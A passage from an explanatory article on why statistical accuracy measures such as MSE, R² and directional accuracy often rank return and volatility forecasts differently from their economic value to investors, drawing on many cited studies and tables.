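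Cederburg and colleagues confirm the mechanism for the market alone. They split an alpha of 4.63% a year into 4.87% from the persistence of volatility and −0.24% from the relation between volatility and later returns. So it was possible to forecast the market's risk without giving up much return. It remains doubtful whether an investor could have known this beforehand. Johannes and colleagues found no significant benefit from timing volatility alone, but they estimated volatility from monthly returns. Moreira and Muir used daily returns, which show a change in volatility much sooner, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

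### Better volatility forecasts, different portfolios

MSE doesn't always rank variance forecasts by their value to an investor either. In *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?*, Wade (2026) forecast the weekly volatility of 465 large US stocks with simple regressions and several neural networks, including graph neural networks, which let each stock's forecast depend on related stocks. Wade then used the forecasts in four portfolio rules over 103 weeks in 2024 and 2025.

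One rule was to minimize portfolio variance. The table shows results for the simplest regression and the three models that ranked first on at least one measure. Rank correlation measures how well a model orders stocks from least to most volatile each week.

| Model | MSE of volatility forecasts | Rank correlation | Portfolio volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regression for each stock | 0.0329 | 0.405 | 9.9% | 0.64 |
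| Graph based on 63-day correlations | 0.0298 | 0.426 | 10.5% | 0.79 |
| Combination of graphs | 0.0316 | 0.438 | 10.9% | 0.91 |
| Graph based on industry sectors | 0.0315 | 0.428 | 10.4% | 0.98 |

The three graph models in the table also used market-wide data such as the VIX and credit spreads. Wade's main finding is that the lowest MSE, the best ranking and the highest Sharpe ratio each came from a different model.

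This portfolio rule is designed to minimize variance, and the simplest regression achieved the lowest portfolio volatility of any model in the study despite having one of the highest MSEs. The sector model had a better Sharpe ratio because its portfolio returned 15.3% a year, compared with 11.3% for the regression's. But the models were forecasting volatility, not returns, so much of that difference may be luck. With only two years of data, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.7. The stocks were also current members of the S&P 500, so the sample leaves out companies that did badly enough to drop out of the index.

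The other three rules gave less encouraging results. Weighting each stock by the inverse of its forecast volatility did worse than weighting all stocks equally, whichever model made the forecasts. A strategy that bought low-volatility stocks and shorted high-volatility ones lost money with every model, because many volatile technology stocks did very well in those two years.

The remaining rule adjusted the total amount invested to target a volatility of 10% a year, and its Sharpe ratio was negative for every model, which is odd for a period when stocks rose. The portfolios' volatility was only 5–6%, so they were probably less than half invested. Their returns of 3–4.5% a year look as if the uninvested cash earned no interest, although the Sharpe ratio subtracts the Treasury bill rate of about 5%. If so, the negative ratios result more from this treatment of cash than from the forecasts.

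### Skill and scale

A model's MSE may rise in turbulent markets only because returns vary more, so it helps to compare the model with the benchmark in the same months. But the difference between their MSEs can also grow with volatility, even when the model's skill is constant. The table shows two models, each of which is equally skilled in calm and turbulent months under a different definition of skill. Model C always explains 1% of the variance of returns. Model D's forecasts are always correctly scaled and have a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points. Squared errors are in squared percentage points, and γ is 3.

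| | Model C, calm | Model C, turbulent | Model D, calm | Model D, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark MSE | 9.00 | 64.00 | 9.00 | 64.00 |
| Model MSE | 8.91 | 63.36 | 8.80 | 63.80 |
| Reduction in MSE | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R² | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Gain, per year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |

Model C's R² shows that the model neither breaks down nor works best in a crisis, although a researcher might conclude the former from its MSE alone or the latter from its reduction in MSE. Model D's R² does fall in turbulent months because returns are noisier, even though its forecasts contain exactly as much information about expected returns as before. This fall matters to the investor because the certainty-equivalent gain falls too.

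To test for a change in skill, a researcher first has to define constant skill. If it means a constant R², the natural test divides each month's difference between the benchmark's and the model's squared errors by the forecast variance, then checks whether the result changes with volatility. If it means a constant amount of information about expected returns, the test should use the differences without dividing them.

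The difference between two forecasts' squared errors for the same month is much less noisy than the squared errors, because the squared return appears in both and cancels. If monthly volatility is 8% and the forecasts are 0.45 percentage points apart, the standard deviation of a single month's squared error is about 90 squared percentage points, while that of the difference is about 7.

Splitting a test into calm and turbulent months is safer with the volatility forecast made before each month than with the volatility that followed. Large market falls usually come with high volatility, so a group of months with high realized volatility contains too many bad returns, and any pessimistic forecast will look skillful there. Johnson demonstrates a related mistake in an older method, which reduces the weight of observations with large errors after the returns are known. In simulated histories where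 the variance risk premium had no predictive power, that method found a significant positive relation 71% of the time.

Recession dates have a similar weakness, because economists decide on them afterwards. Neely and colleagues' dividend-yield forecasts were valuable only in recessions. A change in scale can't explain this, because it would not turn a gain of about zero into a large one. The result suggests that the forecasts were better in recessions, though there were few recessions and an investor would not have known their dates in time. *The Economic Value of Predicting Stock Index Returns and Volatility* avoids part of this problem by looking at volatility directly, and also finds that returns seem easier to forecast when volatility is high.

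Forecasting skill may change with volatility. Brou and Luger (2026) argue in *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* that changes in volatility contain information about whether the next return will be positive, which a linear regression can miss. But whether skill rises or falls with volatility may depend on the model and on what it forecasts. Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, cite two studies in which machine learning beat a standard regression at forecasting volatility itself. The advantage was clearest when volatility was not extreme in one study and when it was high in the other.

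## Direction and order instead of size

An investor who follows the portfolio rule needs to know how large the expected return is. A trader who always buys or sells short exactly one futures contract needs only its sign, because the trader earns

sign of forecast × realized return

Similarly, a fund that buys the most promising stocks and shorts the least promising ones needs only the order of the forecasts. Squared error penalizes both users' models for errors that lose them no money.

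### Profits from interest-rate forecasts

In *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, Leitch and Tanner (1991) asked why companies pay for professional forecasts whose root mean squared error or mean absolute error is often about the same as a naive model's. They measured the profits from using such forecasts and found that profits were only very weakly related to the usual error measures.

Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, summarize Leitch and Tanner's results for forecasts of Treasury bill rates. Profits were not significantly correlated with root mean squared error, and the correlation often had the wrong sign, meaning that less accurate forecasts earned more. Profits were significantly correlated with directional accuracy, the share of periods in which the forecast has the same sign as the outcome. Leitch and Tanner suggested that directional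 accuracy might be a better guide to a forecast's quality, and that least squares may be the wrong method for many studies of economic behavior.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. *Economic evaluation of financial forecasting* (Acar, 1993) derives how a trader's return correlates with measures of forecast accuracy when market returns are normally distributed and unpredictable. In a single period, the trader's return has a correlation of 0.80 with whether the forecast had the right sign. Its correlation with the squared error depends on how much the forecasts vary, and is never stronger than −0.56. If the forecasts' standard deviation is a tenth of the market returns', as in a well-scaled model with an R² of 1%, the correlation is only −0.11.

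But squared errors vary mostly because the squared return varies, and that term cancels when a forecast is compared with a forecast of zero. Under Acar's assumptions, the improvement over the zero forecast has a correlation of about 0.80 with the trader's return. So a weak correlation between profits and raw squared errors across periods is weak evidence against squared error. When squared error and profits rank models differently over the same periods, the more likely reason is that the models' forecasts differ in scale.

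Another of Acar's examples has the same kind of conflict. Daily returns contain trends that last five days on average and account for 3% of the variance. One forecaster gets the duration right but thinks the trends account for only 1% of the variance. A second makes the same mistake and also thinks the trends last 20 days. Compared with the best possible forecast, MSE is 0.06% higher for the first forecaster and 0.05% higher for the second. Yet the first loses 0.1% of the possible profit and the second loses 20.8%. The first forecaster's predictions are too small but nearly always have the same sign as the best forecast.

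Later studies mostly agree with Leitch and Tanner. Moosa and Vaz (2015), in *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading*, applied three models to 45 currency pairs and found that profits were more strongly correlated with directional accuracy than with the size of the errors. They also note that forecasting the right direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade. One reason is that interest rates also affect the profit. If a trader borrows at 5% to hold a currency that pays 2%, and the currency rises by 1% as predicted, the trader still loses 2%. Forecasting the sign of the excess return avoids this problem. Han (2006), in *Return Predictability, Economic Profits, and Model Mis-Specification*, found that investors seemed to do better if they predicted only the sign of returns.

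Dorfman and McIntosh tested error measures as a way to choose between forecasters. In each of 64 quarters, they traded one hog futures contract on whichever of three price forecasts had the best record over the previous year, judged by a given measure. Choosing by MSE earned an average of $341 a quarter, while choosing by past profit earned $669. But the standard deviation was over $2,000 a quarter, so the difference may well be luck.

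The same directional accuracy can also be worth very different amounts. In their simulations of daily trading in 1988, being right 55% of the time had a certainty-equivalent value, after trading costs, of −$1,879 a year for a corn contract and $5,157 for a soybean contract. Soybean prices moved much more that year, so each correct call earned more.

### From directional accuracy to R-squared

Researchers often report models with respectable directional accuracy and a negative R². Zhang (2026), in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy*, derives a formula that makes this less surprising. Suppose a forecaster picks the right sign with probability p, and this probability is the same for large and small moves. The forecast that minimizes MSE then has the chosen sign and a size of

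p × expected size − (1 − p) × expected size = (2p − 1) × expected size

At 55% accuracy, the best forecast is only a tenth of the expected move. R² against a forecast of zero is the mean squared forecast divided by the mean squared return, which gives

R² = κ · (2·DA − 1)²

where DA is directional accuracy and

κ = (mean of |z|)² / mean of z²

with z standing for the return divided by its forecast volatility. If every standardized move had the same size, κ would be 1. It falls as more of the variance comes from a few very large moves. For normal returns κ is 0.64, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using daily data.

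With a κ of 0.55, 55% accuracy implies an R² of only 0.55%, and 60% accuracy implies 2.2%. According to a review Zhang cites, most financial forecasts have directional accuracy in this range. When R² is this low, even a small flaw in the forecasts can make it negative.

Zhang simulated several such flaws by generating random sign forecasts with accuracies from 50% to 100%, then multiplying them by an estimate of volatility and a scaling factor. When the factor came from a regression, R² matched the formula, except that it was sometimes negative at modest accuracies because the correct forecasts happened to fall in calm periods. Most of the negative values came from forecasts with a fixed factor. Zhang also simulated forecasts that were larger when their sign was going to be right. Their R² was far above the formula's value, but making such forecasts requires knowing the future.

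Zhang attributes the fixed factor's poor results to a failure to adjust the forecasts to market turbulence. But those forecasts include the volatility estimate, so the factor itself is the more likely cause. With a κ of 0.55, a factor that is ideal at 60% accuracy gives an R² of zero at 55% and −1.3% at 52%.

Sampling noise can also make the measured R² of a perfectly scaled forecast negative. With 20 years of monthly returns, the standard error of R² is about one percentage point when the true value is 0.55%, so the measured R² would be negative more than a quarter of the time.

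### Are large moves as hard to call as small ones?

Zhang's formula assumes that a forecast's sign is right equally often for large and small moves, which isn't true of ordinary forecasting models. For the earlier asset, with an expected excess return of 0.45% or −0.45% and a volatility of 4.5%, a forecaster who knows the expected return gets the sign right in 54.0% of months. But if returns are normal, the sign is right in only 51.1% of months with a 1% move in either direction, and in 60.9% of those with a 10% move. A positive expected return makes a 10% gain much more likely than a 10% loss, but a 1% gain only slightly more likely than a 1% loss.

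The forecast's true R² is 1%, while Zhang's formula gives 0.4%. The gap is wider if the forecasts also vary in strength, because a strong forecast has the right sign more often than a weak one. The table shows the R² implied by each level of accuracy when returns are normal, volatility is constant and forecasts are perfectly scaled.

| Directional accuracy | Zhang's formula (κ = 0.64) | Forecasts of two equal sizes, up and down | Normally distributed forecasts |
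|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |

The last column applies to a correctly specified linear regression with a normal predictor, and R² in that case is almost four times what the formula gives. Zhang proposes the formula as a benchmark for detecting an ability to time direction, but a plain regression would exceed it without any special timing ability.

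Changing volatility can have the opposite effect. If the expected excess return is always 0.5%, a forecast of "up" is right in 56.6% of months when volatility is 3% and in 52.5% when it is 8%. Correct calls are therefore more common in calm months, when moves are small. The formula gives the R² of a forecaster whose chance of being right is unrelated to the size of the move, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on R² in general.

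### Often right and still losing

Suppose the market moves by 1% in ten months of a year and by 8% in the other two. Model A forecasts a 0.5% move every month and gets the direction right in the ten small months but wrong in the two large ones. Model B also forecasts a 0.5% move every month, but gets the direction right only in the two large months.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy | 83% | 17% |
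| Total return from going long or short | −6% | +6% |
| R² against a forecast of zero | −6.5% | 2.2% |

Directional accuracy ranks the losing model far ahead, while R² ranks the models correctly. R² depends on the product of forecast and return, so for forecasts of the same size, a correct call on an 8% move counts eight times as much as one on a 1% move.

R² doesn't always identify the more profitable forecast, however. Jordà and Taylor (2011), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, consider a currency that rises or falls by 1% or 2%, with all four outcomes equally likely. One signal predicts the 1% moves perfectly but adds a large random error to its forecasts of the 2% moves. A second signal predicts the 2% moves perfectly and adds the same error to its forecasts of the 1% moves. Both have a root mean squared error of 7.07. The first signal predicts the right sign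 slightly more often, 79.0% of the time against 77.0%, but it earns only 0.66% per period, while the second earns 1.04%.

### Markets that usually rise

A forecaster can also raise directional accuracy by saying "up" every month. In a market with a mean excess return of 0.6% a month and a volatility of 4.5%, that forecast is right about 55% of the time if returns are normally distributed. An accuracy of 55% may therefore reflect no timing skill. Zhang's formula doesn't distinguish timing skill from always saying "up", because its benchmark is a forecast of zero instead of the historical average.

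The Pesaran–Timmermann test, which M. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published in 1992, corrects for this. If outcomes are positive in a share P of months and forecasts are positive in a share Q, a forecaster with no timing ability should be right in a share

P·Q + (1 − P)·(1 − Q)

of months. The test statistic is the actual share minus this one, divided by the standard error of the difference. In large samples, values above about 1.65 are significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

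Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero (2006), in *Forecasting Stock Price Changes*, applied it to monthly forecasts of the S&P 500's excess return from 1968 to 2002. The four methods in the table had the same directional accuracy. MSE is in squared percentage points.

| Forecast | Correct overall | Correct in up months | Correct in down months | Test statistic | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 59.6% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 20.7 |
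| Regression chosen by adjusted R² | 59.6% | 97% | 4% | 0.75 | 21.5 |
| Average of all regressions | 59.6% | 83% | 25% | 2.01 | 20.3 |
| Regression chosen by the posterior information criterion | 59.6% | 69% | 46% | 3.07 | 22.6 |

The regression in the bottom row predicted a rise in 63% of months. Without timing ability, it should have been right in 52.5% of months, but it was right in 59.6%. Of the eight methods in the study, it had the highest test statistic and also the highest MSE.

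Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero are skeptical of all these models. They simulated 5,000 forecasters who tossed a coin each month, and argue that coin tossing could explain the apparent skill, because a coin also gets about half of the down months right. But a coin gets only half of the up months right, while the regression got 69%. The regression had a higher test statistic than 99% of the coin tossers. However, it was the best of several models, so this is weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

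The Kuipers score is the share of up months forecast correctly plus the share of down months forecast correctly, minus one. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* links it to the economic evaluation of forecasts. The score is zero for the historical average and 0.15 for the regression in the bottom row. Like the Pesaran–Timmermann test, it ignores the size of the moves, so Model A in the earlier example would still do well.

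Both measures also depend on where the forecaster draws the line between "up" and "down". Jordà and Taylor vary this threshold and record the shares of up and down months that the model gets right at each setting. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen up month had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen down month. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it doesn't penalize a model for forecasts that are all too high. Jordà and Taylor applied their methods to Welch and Goyal's predictors and found that several produced consistently profitable trades out of sample.

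### Ordering stocks

Researchers who forecast returns for many stocks usually turn the forecasts into a long-short portfolio. Each month they sort the stocks by forecast return, buy the top tenth and sell short the bottom tenth. The portfolio's return is the difference between the two groups' average returns.

Adding a constant c to every forecast leaves their order unchanged, so the long-short portfolio holds the same stocks and earns the same return. But if the original forecasts were unbiased, adding c raises the expected MSE by c². Suppose stocks have a volatility of 15% a month and a model has an R² of 0.4% measured against a forecast of zero, like the best neural network in Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study. Adding five percentage points to every forecast raises MSE by 25, from about 224 to 249, and lowers R² to about −10.7%.

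The added number can even differ from month to month. A model that cannot predict the overall market may therefore still be useful for choosing between stocks. The same model would be useless or even harmful to an investor deciding how to divide money between stocks and Treasury bills.

Rank correlation, which Wade used for volatility forecasts, is the correlation between the stocks' ranks by forecast and their ranks by realized return, and researchers usually compute it each month and average the results. For n stocks without ties,

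rank correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / [n·(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a stock's two ranks. The table gives an example in which the investor buys the stock that a model ranks first and shorts the one it ranks fifth.

| | Return | Rank from Model C | Rank from Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| Stock 2 | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| Stock 3 | 1% | 3 | 3 |
| Stock 4 | 0% | 2 | 5 |
| Stock 5 | −8% | 5 | 4 |
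| **Rank correlation** | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Long-short return** | | 18% | 2% |

Model D has the better rank correlation, but Model C's long-short return is nine times as large because it identifies the best and worst stocks. Rank correlation treats a mistake of a given number of places the same anywhere in the order. The long-short return ignores the middle of the order and depends on the gap between the realized returns of the stocks ranked highest and lowest. This makes it closer to what an investor earns, but also noisier.

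### Sorting by the probability of a good return

A forecaster can also order stocks by their chance of doing well. He, Lyu and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, used 94 company characteristics to predict the probability that each US stock would beat the market in the next month. If returns are normal, this probability is

Φ(expected outperformance / volatility of outperformance)

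where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A stock that should beat the market by 1%, with a relative volatility of 10%, has a 54.0% chance of doing so. One that should beat it by 0.8%, with a relative volatility of 5%, has a 56.4% chance. Sorting by expected return puts the first stock ahead, while sorting by probability puts the second ahead because its outperformance is more reliable.

From 1987 to 2020, long-short portfolios based on these probabilities had annual Sharpe ratios of 1.27 to 1.51. A simple logistic regression reached 1.46, similar to the best neural networks trained to forecast returns. Combining the probability portfolios with portfolios based on return forecasts raised the range to 1.64–1.74. The same general conclusion held when He and colleagues predicted the probability of a positive excess return, meaning that a stock beats the risk-free rate.

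The same models look almost worthless when judged by directional accuracy. They were right about 54% of the time, but predicting that every stock would trail the market would have been right about as often, because only 46.4% of stocks beat it in an average month. Directional accuracy doesn't distinguish a 30% probability of beating the market from a 49% probability, but the portfolio depends on that difference.

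Forecasting which stocks will do well explains only part of the portfolios' success. Stocks with high predicted probabilities tend to have low volatility, so He and colleagues scaled every group of stocks to the past volatility of the bottom group before computing the long-short return. Volatility measures were also among the most important predictors. So some of the information that the probabilities add to return forecasts is probably about risk.

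## How often the rankings disagreed in comparative studies

Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do return prediction models add economic value?*, measured both the accuracy and the economic value of a large set of stock-return models that let average returns and volatility change over time. Models very often had a higher out-of-sample MSE than a constant-premium forecast but still added economic value when an investor traded on them. Across models, accuracy and economic value were generally positively correlated, but only weakly, so accuracy explained little of the differences in economic value.

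For one asset with a known, constant variance and no position limits or trading costs, the correlation between the reduction in MSE and the certainty-equivalent gain would be exactly 1 in any test period. A weak correlation therefore means that at least one of these conditions did not hold for many of the models. Changing volatility is an obvious possible cause, because the MSE of the return forecasts does not measure how well a model forecasts variance.

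### Predictors of the whole market

The correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 that Guo and Wachter found between out-of-sample R² and alpha is also weak, since differences in R² accounted for only 4–9% of the variation in alpha. They point out that R², unlike portfolio returns, is penalized when the market moves further in the investor's favor than expected. But the benchmark forecast's error also grows in such a month. If a model forecasts 1%, the historical average is 0.5% and stocks gain 6%, the model's squared error is 25 and the historical average's is 30.25, so the surprise helps the model's R².

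The scale of the forecasts is a more likely cause. Guo and Wachter adjust each portfolio to the same target volatility, cap the market position at three times wealth in either direction, and never use a numerical return forecast. A regression coefficient that is far too large can therefore greatly reduce a predictor's R² without affecting its alpha.

An earlier version of Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's review, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, was similarly disappointing about accuracy, although a handful of variables still performed reasonably well on data to 2020. The review also tested simple timing rules, which Salcher and colleagues describe and reuse:

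- Buy the market if the forecast is above the median of the model's past forecasts, and otherwise sell it short. A milder version sells short only if the forecast is in the lowest quarter.
- Use the same signals, but stay out of the market instead of selling short.
- Take a position equal to the forecast minus its past median, divided by the standard deviation of past forecasts.

All of these rules compare a forecast with the same model's earlier forecasts, so doubling every forecast or adding 2% to each would leave the positions unchanged. A model with a very low R² can therefore still do well.

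The choice of portfolio rule alone can also make a significant predictor show no gain over holding the market. In a market with a mean excess return of 0.6% a month and a volatility of 4.5%, a predictor with a monthly R² of 1% is very good by the usual standards. If its forecasts are correctly scaled and normally distributed, a rule that buys when the forecast is above its median and sells short when it is below earns about 0.36% a month. Holding the market earns 0.6% with about the same volatility. The rule gives up the equity premium by selling short half the time, and the predictor would need an R² of about 2.8% to make up for that.

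Cederburg, Johnson and O'Doherty found other strong predictors with little economic value. CXO Advisory, a site that summarizes investment research, gives figures from an earlier version of their study, which covered 25 predictors of the US market with data through 2017. For an investor with moderate risk aversion, a one-month horizon and constant volatility, the in-sample certainty-equivalent gain ranged from 0.03% a year for the dividend-earnings ratio to 4.37% for the variance risk premium.

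The 4.37% figure probably depends heavily on assuming constant volatility, because the variance risk premium's apparent predictive power came largely from the few very volatile periods that Johnson identified. An investor who holds less stock when volatility is high would profit less from those months.

Han (2006) compared models ranging from a simple vector autoregression, which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables, to nonparametric models. The more elaborate models were significantly better statistically but did not consistently produce better portfolios than the simple one. Errors in the size of the forecasts are a plausible reason, since investors in the study seemed to do better when they ignored size.

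### Absolute loss, squared loss and utility

The accuracy ranking can depend on how a researcher measures errors. Brou and Luger forecast the S&P 500's monthly excess return with linear regressions, averages of regressions, models with changing volatility or regimes, and models that forecast a return's sign and size separately. They used one to eight predictors, chose among them with data from 1948 to 1981, and tested the forecasts on the 487 months to the end of 2021.

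With few predictors, the sign-and-size models beat the benchmarks more reliably on absolute error than on squared error. Their improvements in squared error came mostly at intermediate numbers of predictors and could disappear with many predictors. A few large misses raise squared error much more than absolute error, and a model with many estimated coefficients is more likely to produce such misses.

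Brou and Luger compared two ways of linking the sign and size of returns. The two methods often had similar forecast accuracy but differed more visibly in market-timing results and investor utility. Their method, which makes the probability of a positive return depend on the size of the move, frequently produced large economic gains relative to standard benchmarks. The rival method occasionally did better, usually by a modest amount.

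They also compared two sets of predictors, one chosen for the lowest MSE and one for how well its forecasts separated rising months from falling ones, measured by the area under the curve that Jordà and Taylor recommend. The sets overlapped a lot, but those chosen by MSE did worse out of sample, particularly for the linear regression.

An artificial example from the same article shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose one signal determines whether the next return is positive, and a second, unrelated signal determines its size:

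return = sign(X₁) · |X₂|

with X₁ and X₂ independent and normally distributed. A model with this formula predicts every return perfectly. The best linear regression forecasts (2/π)·X₁, ignores X₂ completely and has an R² of only about 40%. But the regression's forecast always has the right sign. A trader who always buys or sells one contract would therefore earn the same profit from both models, while an investor who varies the position would want the better one.

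### When the portfolio formula breaks the link

Salcher and colleagues mixed a share λ of the actual next return into each forecast. This experiment is useful because it changes accuracy while keeping the portfolio rule fixed. For the US market, every version of the forecast beat a forecast of zero once λ reached 3%, and beat the historical average once λ reached 4%. Almost all the timing strategies lost money when λ was zero and made money as λ rose.

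Their optimized portfolios of US industries behaved very differently:

| Industries in portfolio | Mean monthly return, λ = 0 | Mean monthly return, λ = 10% | Monthly volatility, λ = 0 | Monthly volatility, λ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 59% | 296% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 125% | 437% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 25.2% | 142% | 805% |

With 10 industries, the monthly Sharpe ratio peaked at 0.138 when λ was 5%. With 30 industries, it was 0.087 at a λ of 2% and 0.046 at 10%. Certainty-equivalent returns would look far worse. Putting the averages for 10 industries into the mean-variance formula with a γ of 3 gives −50% a month at a λ of zero and about −1,300% at 10%. Such portfolios would go bankrupt almost at once, so no investor could hold them.

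The extreme weights come partly from dispersed forecasts and partly from the formula that Salcher and colleagues use. A mean-variance investor who can hold Treasury bills would hold Σ⁻¹f/γ, where f is the vector of forecasts, Σ is the covariance matrix and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Salcher and colleagues instead divide Σ⁻¹f by the sum of its elements, so that the weights add up to 100%.

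That sum can be close to zero or negative. With two uncorrelated assets of equal variance and forecasts of 1.0% and −0.9%, the formula puts 1,000% of wealth in the first asset and −900% in the second. If the forecasts change slightly to 0.9% and −1.0%, the weights become −900% and 1,000%, so the investor shorts the asset with the positive forecast and buys the one with the negative forecast. As λ rises, the average forecast stays about the same while the forecasts spread out, which probably brings the sum close to zero more often. The experiment therefore shows that a bad portfolio formula can perform badly even with very accurate forecasts, but it is weak evidence that accuracy hurts a mean-variance investor.

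Salcher and colleagues also propose a modified MSE that multiplies each asset's squared error by the absolute size of the position in it, so errors on assets the investor doesn't hold add nothing to the total. Because this measure depends on the portfolio formula as well as the forecasts, it can't be used to tell a bad forecast from a bad formula.

In their *Journal of Forecasting* article, Salcher and colleagues report that the MSE-based measures used to tune or choose models often correlate weakly or even negatively with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. Using simulated and real returns and several well-known portfolio strategies, they measure how much each simplifying assumption behind RMSE contributes to the problem.

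The ranking of correlation forecasts can also depend on the measure used. *Shifting Correlations* (2026) forecasts the correlation between US stocks and Treasury bills, with and without information on trade-policy uncertainty and political regimes. Under one statistical loss function, the standard model without this information ranked first, and a version with trade-policy uncertainty was statistically as good. When the loss was the risk of a minimum-variance portfolio, a test that eliminates significantly worse models excluded the standard one. The test period ran only from January 2023 to April 2025, so a few episodes may explain the difference.

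### Foundation models for daily stock returns

The November 2026 version of *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* has some of the most detailed results for learned predictors. It covers about 18 million daily returns on US stocks from 2001 to 2023. The simulated investor rebuilds a long-short portfolio of the top and bottom tenths of stocks every day, with half the total position on each side.

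The foundation models in the table are versions of Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM. Some were used ready-made, some were trained further on stock returns ("fine-tuned"), and some were trained only on US stock returns ("from scratch"). CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the strongest conventional model. All models used data from the past 512 trading days, and the Sharpe ratios are annual and before costs.

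| Model | R² against zero | Directional accuracy | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| Chronos, ready-made | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, ready-made | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 | −0.25 |
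| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 | −0.07 |

Every R² is negative, but four of the seven equal-weighted portfolios have Sharpe ratios above 2.9. Toto, another ready-made model, is a more extreme case, with an R² of −110.78% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10. Its squared errors were more than twice those of a zero forecast, so its forecasts must have been roughly as large as the returns themselves. A long-short portfolio ignores this. (Toto's result may also have benefited from hindsight, since the data used to train public models can overlap with the test period.)

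Retraining TimesFM on global returns lowered its R² by another 30.5 percentage points, to about −45%, but reduced its Sharpe ratio only from 3.61 to 3.30. The forecasts became much less accurate about the size of returns but ranked the stocks almost as well.

Scale doesn't explain all of the disagreement. With 252 days of past returns, fine-tuning reduced Chronos's errors, improving its R² from −2.49% to −1.85%. But it also removed most of the useful ordering in the forecasts, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.07.

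Given only five days of past returns, ready-made TimesFM had a Sharpe ratio of −4.16. It seems to have expected recent moves to continue, when daily returns tend to reverse. Its forecasts were informative but ranked returns backwards, so an investor who knew this in advance could have traded against them. A poor R² doesn't distinguish this model from one that has learned nothing, whose Sharpe ratio should be near zero.

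The ranking also depends on whether stocks are weighted equally, which favors CatBoost, or by company size, which favors Chronos. Among the smallest quarter of companies, trading on CatBoost earned 126% a year before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 12.69. Among the largest quarter, it earned 1.4% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.16, while Chronos trained from scratch had a Sharpe ratio of 0.82. Yet CatBoost had a higher R² for both small and large companies.

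Most of the profits disappear after plausible costs. The study charged 0.2% a day on every position, including those the investor simply held, so the charge isn't an estimate of actual trading costs. It adds up to about 50% a year and lowers CatBoost's Sharpe ratio from 6.39 to −0.47.

It also reversed the order of two versions of TimesFM, one trained on global returns and company characteristics and the other on global returns and artificial time series.

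| Extra training data | Return before costs, per year | Volatility | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company characteristics | 50.0% | 6.6% | 7.62 | −0.07 |
| Artificial series | 50.8% | 7.2% | 7.07 | 0.06 |

The first version had the higher Sharpe ratio before costs because its volatility was lower. Once trading costs took up nearly the whole return, the second version's extra 0.8% mattered more. Costs did not change the R² of either model, which was about −1.3% for the first and −1.6% for the second. CatBoost had a higher R², at −0.03%, but a lower Sharpe ratio than either before costs.

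### Predictors that investors could have known

Machine-learning studies usually give their models predictors from published research, even for years before that research was published. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, measured how much this hindsight matters. They applied 76 standard transformations, such as changes and ratios, to each of 240 accounting variables. This gave 18,113 usable signals, with no selection based on later success. Boosted regression trees forecast each US stock's return over the next year, and from 1987 to 2019 a long-short portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest.

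The equal-weighted portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.02, and the one weighted by company size had 0.30. Gu, Kelly and Xiu had reported 2.45 and 1.35 for neural networks with published predictors. To check that their models were not simply weaker, Li and colleagues tested them with the predictors from Gu, Kelly and Xiu's study. Trees and shallow neural networks then reached equal-weighted Sharpe ratios of 2.35 to 2.95, and with another set of published predictors the trees reached 3.68.

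Some of the difference may exist because researchers found genuinely better predictors, which an investor today could use. But a simulated investor in 1987 could not have known which predictors those would be. Choosing predictors with hindsight should inflate both out-of-sample R² and profits, so the two scores can agree and both be too high.

Li and colleagues also tried a model that used only each stock's past monthly returns. These are the average long-short returns per month:

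| Predictors | Equal weights, before costs | Equal weights, after costs | Weighted by size, before costs | Weighted by size, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting signals | 0.95% | 0.73% | 0.40% | 0.25% |
| Past returns | 1.38% | −0.97% | 0.78% | −0.29% |

The model based on past returns did better than the one based on accounting signals before trading costs, but after costs it did much worse and lost money. In the equal-weighted version, trading costs were 2.35% a month for the past-return model and 0.22% for the accounting model, whose portfolios changed only once a year.

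### What a correlation across models can show

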